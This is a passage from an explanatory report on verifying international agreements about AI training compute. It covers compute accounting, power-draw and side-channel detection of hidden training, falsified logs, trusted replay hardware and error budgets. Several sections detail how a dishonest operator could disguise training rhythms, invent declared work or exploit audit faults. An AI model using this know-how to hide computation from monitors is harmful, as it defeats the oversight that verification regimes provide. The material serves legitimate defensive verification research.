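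Baker and colleagues also describe a version that needs no permanent storage. The chip keeps its certificates in ordinary memory, alongside a password that the Verifier supplied when the chip started. This memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a Prover that restarts the chip to erase the certificates also erases the password. In another version, the chip sends out its certificates at regular intervals and limits its own functions if it receives no confirmation.

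All of these work only while the chip runs the approved firmware. A second counter could therefore count the clock cycles the chip spends running anything else. Chips would also have to check that the other chips in their cluster follow the same rules, since a chip without the firmware could exchange data with them and log nothing. Developers have built and published a limited version of such certificates, but the complete system is still a proposal.

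### Memory checks

Chips must hold a model in memory while they train it. The Verifier could send a cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory, then ask for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a cluster that returns all of it had little room for an undeclared model at that moment. A server with eight chips of 80 GB each has 640 GB of memory, which a connection carrying 100 GB a second could fill in 6.4 seconds.

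Baker and colleagues mention that network taps might be able to do this if they could also upload data. The check covers only one moment. A Prover with enough warning could move the hidden model to disk and restore it afterwards, so the Verifier would have to run the check at an unpredictable time and know how much other storage the cluster can reach. Each check also interrupts honest work, unless the Verifier asks for data that should be in memory anyway, such as the declared model's weights.

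### Reconciling declared work with capacity

Compute accounting doesn't require a record of the hidden work. The Verifier adds up what the known chips could have done and compares the total with what the Prover declared. Take a data centre with 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second. In 90 days they could perform

$$20{,}000\times10^{15}\times90\times86{,}400\approx1.56\times10^{26}$$

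operations. Real jobs fall well short of this, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of the peak that they achieve is their utilisation. The table compares several assumed values with a declared total of $5.0\times10^{25}$:

| Assumed utilisation | Achievable operations | Unexplained operations |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $5.4\times10^{25}$ | $0.4\times10^{25}$ |
| 45% | $7.0\times10^{25}$ | $2.0\times10^{25}$ |
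| 50% | $7.8\times10^{25}$ | $2.8\times10^{25}$ |

A hidden run of $10^{25}$ operations wouldn't fit at 35% utilisation, but it would fit at about 39%, and at 45% there would be room for one twice that size. The Verifier's conclusion therefore depends on a few percentage points of utilisation that it can't determine from the chips.

An unexplained remainder doesn't show that there was a hidden run. The declared work alone amounts to 32% utilisation, which an honest developer might have because of slow software or frequent breakdowns. The 35% to 45% range is an assumption for this example. Baker and colleagues write that developers already commonly reach about 50% in training, and that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software.

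To be safe, the Verifier should assume that the Prover's software is efficient. It can then convert the declared work into the time it should have taken:

$$\text{chip-days explained}=\frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-day}\times\text{utilisation}}$$

At 45% utilisation, the declared work accounts for 1.29 million of the 1.8 million chip-days. But an honest Prover whose software achieves lower utilisation could not account for the rest. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best efficiency that developers achieve in practice, rather than a theoretical maximum, and helping the Prover to reach it.

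Re-running sampled segments on similar chips gives a better estimate. Suppose the declared program reaches 40% utilization when the Verifier runs it, with no reason to think that the Prover slowed it down on purpose. The declared work then accounts for 1.45 million chip-days and leaves 353,000, enough for $1.2\times10^{25}$ operations. If electricity meters also show that the chips were switched off or idle for 270,000 chip-days, the remainder falls to about 83,000, enough for only $2.9\times10^{24}$ operations, which is well below the threshold.

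The two sides also have to count operations in the same way. During the backward pass, chips often repeat parts of the forward pass because storing the results would take too much memory. Repeating all of it adds about a third to the computation, so $5.0\times10^{25}$ necessary operations would become $6.7\times10^{25}$ actual ones. If the Verifier's estimate included all of this repetition, a Prover that avoided it could hide $1.7\times10^{25}$ other operations. The Verifier could limit how much repetition it accepts, but banning repetition altogether would make training much less efficient.

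Some chips may have done work unrelated to AI. The Verifier can re-run parts of many such programs, for example by starting a physics simulation from a saved state. Cryptocurrency mining is easier to check, because the Verifier can confirm its results almost instantly. Baker and colleagues add that some claims are suspicious in themselves, such as an AI company declaring that it spent $1 billion of computation on weather simulations.

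### What power draw can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so metering the electricity supply should limit how much work the chips can hide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) calculates this limit and measures its components on Nvidia A100 chips.

An energy meter can't distinguish a small amount of energy-intensive work from a large amount of low-energy work, because operations use different amounts of energy. In tests, the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Most of the difference came from the number format, but the data values alone could nearly double the energy used.

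The Verifier has to accept any reading that honest declared work could explain. A dishonest Prover can therefore run its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. Let $C_{\text{dec}}$ be the number of declared operations, $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ the highest and lowest energy that each might use, and $r_{\text{hid}}$ the lowest energy for a hidden operation. Let $\Delta E_0$ be the uncertainty in the energy used for everything else, such as idling and cooling. The number of hidden operations is then at most

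$$C_{\text{hid}}\le\frac{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,C_{\text{dec}}+\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hid}}}$$

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

The measured energy per operation was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for declared work with 16-bit numbers and as little as 0.51 for hidden work with 8-bit numbers. The power for everything else was uncertain by 41 watts. If a chip carries out $10^{14}$ declared operations a second, about a third of an A100's peak, those operations might draw anything from 110 to 219 watts. That range of 109 watts and the 41 watts of other uncertainty add up to 150 watts, so the Prover could hide $2.9\times10^{14}$ 8-bit operations a second, almost three times as many as it declared.

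Kimpson and colleagues express the worst-case amount of hidden work as a percentage of the chip's capacity for 16-bit work. With only a power reading and a confirmed number format, this figure is 116%, which is possible because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. The calculation assumes that the Prover can achieve the best possible value of every quantity at once, which may be impossible. But in a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity without raising total energy use above an honest run's.

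A Verifier that knows more can lower the limit. The last column of the table applies the A100 shares to the data centre in the example above. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips and give no formula for a whole facility.

| What the Verifier knows | Largest hidden share of capacity | Hidden operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw and the declared number format | 1.16 | $1.8\times10^{26}$ |
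| Also the energy that the declared work uses, from re-running it | 0.34 | $5.3\times10^{25}$ |
| Also that hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two measured language-model layers | 0.071 | $1.1\times10^{25}$ |
| Also that the chip was busy throughout, so its other power use was higher than a cold chip's | 0.059 | $9.2\times10^{24}$ |

Only the last row is below a threshold of $10^{25}$. Every row holds only if the declared work really ran. To reach the figure of 0.34, the Verifier must also know the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. Without knowing the clock speed, re-running the declared work only lowers the limit to about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for observing the clock from outside is ready for use. They also assume that energy use on the Verifier's chips differs from that on the Prover's by only 0.05 picojoules per operation.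 Their A100s differed by less than this, but they haven't compared different types of chip.

If the hidden work also used 16-bit numbers, the first limit would fall from 1.16 to 0.66 and the second from 0.34 to 0.23. Kimpson and colleagues consider 16-bit numbers likely for hidden training. That assumption is weaker for newer chips, since the major AI companies now widely train with 8-bit numbers.

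### Recognising hidden training

A Verifier that can't measure how much work is hidden may still be able to recognise training from a site's power draw. This is most useful at a site that has declared only inference. In a large training run, the chips alternate between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls at regular intervals.

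In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a detector for this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They simulated a data centre in which one large job, either training or inference, accounts for 90% of peak power and eight small training jobs share the rest. The detector divides five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next.

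When the operator hid nothing, the detector found at least 96% of the large training jobs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods that had no such job. This held even when the length of the training steps drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, as long as the site's power supply doesn't smooth out the rhythm in the power draw.

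A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period would mean about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive periods in a test designed to falsely flag no more than one site in 1,000, however long the test runs.

They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Seven hid the training in at most 24% of the five-minute periods. The eighth, which made the training schedule very irregular, hid it in up to 73%, but the combined test still caught 87% of these runs within a day. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter language model, this disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same loss by 93%. Another version increased it by 267%, and within six hours the test had caught every run that used that version.

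If the 93% penalty also applied to large models, a hidden run that would normally take $10^{25}$ operations would need $1.93\times10^{25}$. In the example data centre, this would use up nearly all the unexplained computation even at 45% utilisation. Disguising a hidden run therefore makes it easier to find through compute accounting.

The detection rates come entirely from simulated power readings. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but the inference part is invented from general descriptions of how inference systems work. Other repetitive jobs, including some kinds of inference, could also trigger the detector. An operator could hide the rhythm with batteries that charge and discharge in time with the training steps. The Verifier could then meter the power between the batteries and the chips, or meter the batteries themselves, since their charging and discharging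 would follow the same rhythm. The declared work at the example data centre is itself training, so the detector would find the declared run and couldn't easily show that there was another.

#### Measuring each chip

Sensors on individual chips give a more detailed signal. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 types of non-AI work. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen before.

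They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise in turn, after training it on the other three. It recognised at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the moment when the weights change raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. With a 69% slowdown, a hidden run would need more than three times as many chip-days.

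In November, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a check that learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. Unlike a classifier, it needs no examples of training. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, using a model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

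In continuous monitoring, the check raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five successive windows. It detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden between periods of declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, although an alarm was already active when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It raised none during the half-hour of declared inference, but that test was too short to rule out a rate of several an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 2,300 an hour across 20,000 chips.

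This approach depends on what the recordings of declared work contain. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the check was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which a Verifier would notice immediately. Mixing training into the recordings was more dangerous, because the check then missed some hidden training but seemed to work normally, raising no alarms on declared work. In one test, 18 windows of training among more than 300 of declared work were enough to cause this.

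The Verifier must therefore be present when the Prover makes the recordings, to ensure that no training takes place. It should also test the check from time to time with training it knows about, including disguised training, because the corrupted check could still detect ordinary training. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, since scientific computing that the Prover forgot to declare set it off as reliably as training did.

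Chips already report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and similar figures, so the Verifier could use these readings instead of installing probes. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip, over 1,404 runs and about 117 chip-hours. Their classifier for detecting training was 98.2% accurate overall. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% against disguises it hadn't seen before. Against disguises designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%, and including these lowers the average to 92.2%.

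The classifier mistook other work for training about 3% of the time, so if 20,000 chips were doing only permitted work, it would flag about 600 of them at any moment. The accuracy figures also assume that the readings are genuine. A Prover that controls the software could report false ones, so Rahman and Tajdari require chips that protect and sign their readings. External probes avoid this problem, but the Verifier would have to install and protect thousands of them.

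### Declaring work that never ran

Compute accounting gives the Prover a reason to overstate its harmless work. Suppose the chips in the example performed $7.0\times10^{25}$ operations, of which $2.0\times10^{25}$ went into a hidden run. The Prover could declare another $2.0\times10^{25}$ operations of harmless work that never took place, and the accounts would then balance at 45% utilisation. Power readings wouldn't reveal the false declaration either, because the hidden run used the energy that the invented work would have used.

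If the Prover invented the results as well, replay would probably expose it. The false work makes up 29% of the declared total, so seven random checks, weighted by computation, would have a 90% chance of hitting some of it. The Prover would do better to declare work whose results are genuine but took less computation than it claims. Baker and colleagues describe several ways of doing this and possible checks:

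| How the Prover exaggerates | Check |
|---|---|
| It declares the same job, or nearly the same job, several times | Compare submissions and accept few repeats |
| Its declared code includes calculations that don't affect the result, and it skips them | Search the code for unused calculations and compare the model's performance with the amount of training claimed |
| It declares inference whose answers it can predict with less computation | Require the intermediate results as well as the answers |
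| It overstates how much work the chips repeated to save memory | Limit the amount of repetition that counts |

Unused calculations are probably the hardest to detect. A replay that skipped them would still reproduce the declared result exactly, because they don't affect it. A compiler or an AI model that reads code might find them. Comparing performance is less reliable, because an honest but failed experiment would look just as suspicious.

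If the chips commit to many intermediate results at every step during the run, as in the zero-knowledge design, the Prover can't skip a calculation whose result the Verifier might ask for. The Verifier should also limit how slow a declared program may be. Otherwise, the Prover could declare inefficient code, run a faster version and use the time saved for hidden work.

A single invented run of $2.0\times10^{25}$ operations would exceed the threshold and bring legal duties of its own, so the Prover would have reason to spread the operations over many small experiments or declare them as inference. The Verifier therefore can't check only the large training runs. If the Prover declared all $2.0\times10^{25}$ operations as inference with a 405-billion-parameter model, they would correspond to about 25 trillion tokens read or generated. The Verifier could compare that figure with the traffic recorded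 as it left the data centre, or with payments from customers.

### Chips the Verifier doesn't know of

All the methods so far require the Verifier to know where the chips are. Even a registry that covered 99.9% of the more than 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would miss at least 20,000, as many as the example data centre holds.

Shavit's proposed directory would record every chip sale, and random inspections would check it. Baker and colleagues would track each chip from the factory until its owner destroys it. They suggest that hard-to-copy identifiers, and perhaps video cameras, could help the inspectors. Owners of a few chips could be exempt, but then many of them could combine their chips for a large run.

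Inspectors could also search for hidden data centres. Satellite images, including infrared ones, can reveal unusual buildings or heat. Suppliers can report who bought cooling systems and other specialised parts, and auditors can look for unexplained spending. Inspectors who visit a declared data centre during construction can check that it has no hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Baker and colleagues consider each method only a supplement, because a determined state could build underground, disguise the building or spread the training over many small sites.

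Another proposal would make hidden chips useless for prohibited work. Each chip would need regular licences from the Verifier and would stop working properly without them. The Verifier wouldn't have to find the chips, but the lock would have to withstand an owner with years of unsupervised access. The scheme would also give whoever issues the licences the power to shut down another country's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any refusal of a licence.

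People may be a better source of information about hidden sites than any sensor. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and probably leave out many who built or maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office run by the Verifier, so that an employer can't tell which of them reported something. There, the Verifier could show an employee the relevant declarations and ask whether anything is wrong or missing. A state could still restrict a secret project to a small group of loyal staff, and that will become easier as AI takes over more of the work.

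## Checking when neither side trusts the other's hardware

A replay is only as reliable as the records it tests and the computer that runs it. Each side has reason to distrust equipment the other has built, because a Prover that controls the recording device could falsify the records, and a Verifier that controls the checking computer could copy the model.

### Falsified records

Weight snapshots come from firmware on the Prover's own chips. Shavit warns that even if the chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, a Prover with unlimited physical access could steal a chip's secret keys and use them to fake its logs.

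Other tricks leave the chip intact. The Prover could install older firmware that the manufacturer signed before adding logging, so the chip has to refuse earlier versions. The Prover could also wait to install the logging firmware until just before an inspection, unless the chip has to report the installation when it happens. A manufacturer that sided with the Prover could sign firmware with a hidden way to turn logging off.

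The inspections described earlier can reveal later tampering, but they are much less likely to reveal a flaw introduced during manufacture. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an attack in which researchers altered only the impurities that control how silicon conducts. This added no components and left the chip's layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would probably miss it. According to a 2026 survey cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

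A Prover that controls every recorder can also make false but consistent records. Suppose its chips spend February on a forbidden run while it fills their logs with hashes from a harmless run it completed before monitoring began. All the replays pass, because every hash matches a real checkpoint and every checkpoint follows from the one before. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning logs: an intact hash chain and an exact replay show that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the claimed training produced it.

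The Verifier therefore needs evidence from outside the Prover's control. Sending the Prover a random number to include in each log entry isn't enough, because the Prover could put the number next to an old hash. It would help if the number also affected the training, for example by setting the order of the next batches.

A network tap built by the Verifier gives more direct evidence, because it hashes the traffic that crosses the cable. The Prover can use the fibre splitter described earlier to check that the tap sends out only correct hashes. The Prover can also pass the signal through its own repeater, which turns the light into electricity and back to remove any message hidden in the light or its timing. A second splitter lets the Verifier's device confirm that the repeater changed nothing else. Both sides then have to trust only the guards who watch the cables and simple optical parts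 that they can inspect under a microscope.

### Where to repeat the computation

The checking computer has to give the Verifier a true answer without revealing the Prover's model or data.

Shavit proposes a neutral cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The Verifier enters the hashes of the records it wants to test, and the Prover enters the records themselves. The cluster checks that the records match the hashes, replays the segment and reports only "passed" or "failed". It could also answer questions about the run that both sides have agreed on, such as how the model scores on a benchmark. In the example with 1,000 segments, the cluster would need 93 H100s to replay one segment in a day.

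Chips that both sides trust are hard to find. *A system overview* says that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Confidential computing, which cloud companies already sell, relies on the chip's manufacturer instead. The chip runs a program in an enclave, a protected area that the computer's owner can't normally read. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what is running there:

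1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads.
3. The chip signs a report that contains these hashes and a fresh random number from the user.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.

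The Prover and the Verifier can each do this before any secret data enter the enclave. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for inference with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero with a 70-billion-parameter one.

The signed report identifies the program but doesn't limit what the program can do. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that software in an enclave can still send data over the network or write it to disk, so both sides would also have to examine the program. The manufacturer could also secretly give one side the signing keys, which would let that side forge reports.

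The computer's location also matters because, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, manufacturers have traded some resistance to physical attack for speed. A Prover who houses the computer could try to forge the result, and a Verifier who houses it could try to read the model. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described confidential computing as better suited to small checks on one chip than to whole frontier runs. A national regulator that trusts the manufacturer might use it to recompute a single disputed operation.

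The design in *A system overview* works without a chip that both sides trust. It uses at least three small clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party, with hardware and software from different suppliers. The clusters are in the Prover's data centre, cut off from the outside. Each receives the same inputs, and a result leaves only if all the clusters produce it. If the Verifier's cluster included part of the model in its output, that output wouldn't match the others, and if the Prover's cluster reported a false pass, the Verifier's cluster would give a different result.

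Each side would need fast chips to replay training, but it may not be able to secure them against tampering. It could instead use a simple device that it trusts to supervise an ordinary AI chip. The device gives the chip the inputs but withholds the Prover's claimed result, so a compromised chip can't just copy it. When the chip finishes, the device compares its result with the Prover's. But the Prover might still hide an instruction in the inputs for the chip to repeat a particular false calculation.

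| Where the check runs | What both sides must trust | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral cluster | The same chips and building | Nobody can prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw | Proposal |
| Confidential computing | The chip's manufacturer | Physical attacks and leaked keys | On sale, but not ready for frontier training |
| Clusters that check each other | Optical parts and physical security | Different machines must give identical results | Proposal |

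### One audit from hash to answer

*A system overview* follows a single customer's request to a language model through the design:

1. A network tap hashes the request and the model's reply along with the rest of the traffic.
2. The Prover writes a list of what each stretch of hashes contains, such as a reply or a file download.
3. The Verifier later picks some hashes and sends its challenge over a one-way link. One end of this link has a laser but no receiver, and the other a receiver but no laser.
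4. The Prover enters the matching traffic from its own storage, its list, and the details needed to repeat the calculation.
5. Each cluster hashes the traffic, reassembles the request and reply, and runs the model again.
6. Each cluster checks whether the work complied with the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
7. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves through a link that both sides can observe. After a pass, it may contain only the hashes that the Verifier challenged.

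An audit can also end early:

| What happens | What it means |
|---|---|
| The Prover can't supply data that match a hash | The Prover has failed the challenge |
| The replay gives a different result | The declaration was false or something malfunctioned, so an investigation begins |
| The clusters disagree | No result leaves, and an investigation begins |

Because every cluster has to agree, each side can block a result. A Prover that expects to fail could make its own cluster disagree and blame the equipment. The Verifier could cause faults deliberately to leak secrets, since each audit's success or failure can carry one bit. The design therefore limits the number of faults. With a limit of 10 in 1,000 audits, the pattern of failures could still carry about 78 bits. That is far too little to steal a model, but the paper warns that even a few bits from the audit room could matter.

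Auditing a training run is harder because, besides the extra taps, it requires three clusters to repeat each segment. The 15 replays in the earlier example would take about 4,200 chip-days (4.5% of the original run) instead of 1,400.

Their results also have to match exactly. The Prover therefore records the type of chip, the software versions, the batch size and how it split the model, so that other machines can reproduce its order of additions. A commenter on *A system overview* objected that one unpredictable component anywhere in the software would break the replay, and that any update could introduce one. The author replied that common inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training.

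Nobody has built the complete design. The fine-tuning audit in *ReplayAudit* exists, but its auditor loads the checkpoints itself, so the trainer has to trust the auditor with them. The tested version also took its random choices from a local generator instead of a public source that both sides could check.

### What a replay proves to each side

If the two sides use only one replay machine and the Verifier trusts it, the Verifier knows which program ran, on which inputs, and whether it reproduced the recorded result. The Verifier can also inspect the program to see whether it trains a model and how many operations it uses.

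The Prover, however, risks losing its secrets. According to *A system overview*, keeping hidden channels below a few kilobits a second is much easier than removing them completely. At one kilobit a second, the 810 GB of weights in a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 205 years to leak, but a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. Limiting the speed of hidden channels therefore protects the weights much better than it protects short secrets, such as research ideas or customers' messages.

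When only the Prover trusts the machine, the Prover's secrets are safe, but the Verifier can't be sure which program ran. The machine might have produced the right output by copying it from storage. The Verifier can check only what it can control or measure from outside, such as how much data entered the machine and how long the machine ran.

Those limits can still be useful at a site that has declared only inference. Suppose the machine holds a fixed model that the Prover has committed to, and can receive at most 10 MB for each challenge, which is enough for a long prompt. To continue training a 405-billion-parameter model, the machine would need the latest weights and optimiser state, which total 5.7 TB, or 570,000 times the limit. If the machine reproduces the recorded replies within the limit, the Verifier has evidence that the replies didn't depend on newly trained weights.

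This method doesn't work for a declared training run, because the machine has to load a full checkpoint. The Verifier would see hashes go in and a matching hash come out, but couldn't tell whether the declared code and data had produced that output. The Verifier therefore needs either a replay machine it trusts or a zero-knowledge proof.

### Whether states would expose the data

Even if a design would in principle keep everything secret, a state must still feed its code and models into the checking equipment. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart warn that these could be among the most sensitive information a government has, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. A government might refuse because a single undiscovered flaw could expose that information.

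One response, described in *A system overview*, is never to let confidential data leave the Prover's site, even in encrypted form. In that design, the audit room may be as small as three server racks, which makes it easier to guard. A system called CIVET is a precedent from arms control. It analyses radiation measurements from a nuclear warhead on simple hardware, using software that both sides developed, and shows inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. But replaying AI training requires far more complex equipment.

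Scher and Thiergart also suggest methods that need little or no access to code. A data centre could divide its chips into groups (of 128, for example), with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text but not the large weight updates that chips exchange in training. Inspectors could check the cabling and network equipment without seeing code. Scher and Thiergart think such limits could be ready in less than a year, compared with one to five years for partial replay. But the limits would block some permitted work, such as generating video, and new training methods that exchange less data could get around them.

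Another option is to give inspectors one-time access to the code so they can confirm that it performs inference while they record the baseline for power monitoring.

These alternatives could replace replay at sites where a treaty bans large training runs, but they can't show what data a permitted run used or whether it started from an undeclared model. Checking compliance with rules about how developers train would still require a state to allow some form of access to the training transcript.

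### What a mismatch means

An honest Prover can fail a replay even when training is bit-exact, because faulty chips sometimes produce wrong results without warning. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) calls this silent data corruption. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the usual cause is a hidden defect that appears only under certain conditions or after enough wear. The training loss can look normal while the weights drift from their correct values.

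Nobody knows exactly how often this happens. At one silent error per $10^4$ to $10^5$ chip-hours, a run of $10^7$ chip-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 of them, the same range that Peigné and colleagues expect in a large run. This rate is an assumption. Published counts are much lower, but they cover only the errors that engineers noticed:

- *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that silent errors interrupted the training of Llama 3 six times in 54 days on 16,000 chips, or about once per 3.5 million chip-hours. Google estimated one every week or two while training Gemini.
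- *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) counts 37 interruptions from silent errors and other numerical problems on 32,000 chips. Engineers traced all 37 to just seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. If each server held eight chips, the paper's other figures imply about one such interruption per 1.5 million chip-hours.

At the assumed rate, silent errors would make exact replay unreliable for long segments. If the run has 1,000 segments and the errors are spread at random, between 10% and 63% of honest segments contain at least one error. With 10,000 segments, the share falls to between 1% and 10%.

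#### Catching errors during training

The Prover can correct many errors before they reach a checkpoint. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) flag weight updates that look harmful and recompute the latest training step. They tested this on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

*TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would have about 60 unnecessary repeats. The detector caught 71% of the errors inserted into a Llama model and 63% of those inserted into a Qwen model. For the smallest errors, which altered ten numbers, the rates were 43% and 41%. Many of the 100 to 1,000 errors would therefore remain.

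#### Repeating and narrowing the test

A replay takes as much computation as the original segment, so it is about as likely to contain an error. The Verifier should therefore repeat a failed test on different chips before it accuses anyone. An investigation could then proceed in steps, with the Prover revealing more only if the previous step doesn't settle the matter:

1. Compare the replays. If they differ from each other, the checking equipment is probably at fault. If they agree with each other but not with the record, the record is wrong.
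2. Search for the first wrong step and operation, using hashes that the Prover sealed during the run. Hashes from a new run won't help, because the original error is unlikely to happen again.
3. Examine the error. A faulty chip might alter a few numbers in one operation, while replacing a checkpoint changes nearly every weight on every chip at once.
4. Test the chip that did the work and check its history. A fault that the Prover logged before the challenge is more convincing than one it reports afterwards.
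5. Replay more work from the same chip and from others. Innocent errors should cluster on a few faulty machines, as they did on the seven servers.
6. If the cause is still unclear, allow inspectors the further access that both sides agreed on in advance.

None of these steps is conclusive on its own. A defective chip may pass its test because the defect appears only under certain conditions, and a Prover could blame deliberate changes on a chip it knows is faulty.

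Better fault records would help. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a tool that identifies the chip, layer, exact position and size of each error, so operators can compare a chip's fault rate with the cluster's average. The tool works with whole-number arithmetic, so it needs no tolerance for rounding error.

#### Agreeing on an error budget

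The two sides can also agree in advance on how many unexplained failures to accept. Suppose the Verifier replays 500 randomly chosen steps from a run of 100,000, and sets the budget so that an honest Prover has less than a 1% chance of exceeding it:

| Innocent errors in the run | Expected failures in 500 replays | Failures allowed | Share of false steps that gives 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
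| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |

The table assumes that each innocent error affects a different step and that replay always reveals it. With 1,000 innocent errors, the Prover can falsify about five times as many steps as with none before the Verifier has a 90% chance of catching it.

*A system overview* warns that audits will deter a Prover less if it can blame every failure on a malfunction, and that an agreement will collapse if the Verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. The paper leaves the procedure for telling malfunctions from cheating to future work. A commenter added that a cheating Prover could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms until the Verifier learned to ignore them.

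Investigating every failure makes this strategy riskier. If investigators can trace nine out of ten innocent errors to faulty hardware, only 100 of the 1,000 remain unexplained. The Verifier can then cut the failure budget from 11 to 3, and the smallest share of false steps it can reliably detect falls from 2.3% to 1.2%, provided that investigators don't mistake deliberate changes for hardware faults.

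## A worked plan and budget for one large run

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because Meta published the size of its training run, about $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations on 16,384 H100 chips. Peigné and colleagues assume the run cost $100 million, within the published estimates of $60 million to $120 million. Suppose the owner has 100,000 H100s in all and adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts.

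If the chips reach 40% of their peak speed, the main run (pre-training) takes 1.1 million chip-days, or 67 days. In that time, the owner's other 83,616 chips could complete five more runs of this size.

### Choosing the evidence for each claim

The Verifier must decide which claim to check before it gathers any evidence. Shavit lists total computation, the type of data and the share of reinforcement learning steps among the things the Verifier could establish.

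| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| The model took no more than a stated number of operations | Certified starting weights, the model's dimensions, a count of the steps, and proof that the model in use is the last checkpoint | The meaning of the data |
| The data were of the declared kind | A sealed dataset, an order fixed by the seed, replays or memorisation tests, and a review of sampled items | Accounts for chips that never worked on this model |
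| This model had no reinforcement learning stage | The declared code and loss function, replays or proofs, and the same link to the model in use | The meaning of the data, and accounts for other chips |
| The owner did no reinforcement learning on any model | A complete list of chips and an account of all their time | The origin of the declared model's data |

For total computation, *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, applies the hardware formula from the EU's guidelines, which multiplies the number of chips, their running time in seconds, their peak speed and their utilisation:

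$$16{,}384\times5.8\times10^{6}\times10^{15}\times0.4\approx3.8\times10^{25}$$

All four inputs come from the developer. The Verifier can test them with Peigné and colleagues' direct checks for under-declared computation, which cost $15,000 to $25,000. Sampled checks can still miss a jump to weights trained elsewhere, so a lot of unexplained chip time would weaken the conclusion. *A system overview* also warns that a total alone is little evidence of whether a developer followed rules on how it builds or uses its models.

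A claim about data can take the form of a limit on the share that a public classifier would flag. In the proof design, the Prover commits to this limit before training. The Verifier later picks random items, and the Prover proves the classifier's verdicts without revealing the items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the number of items $n$ for a margin $\epsilon$ and a risk of error $\delta$:

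$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For a margin of one percentage point and a 1% risk, the Verifier needs to sample about 23,000 items. A sample of 459 is enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the classifier would flag less than 1% of the dataset, if it flags none of them. Neither sample could show that a particular document is absent from the dataset.

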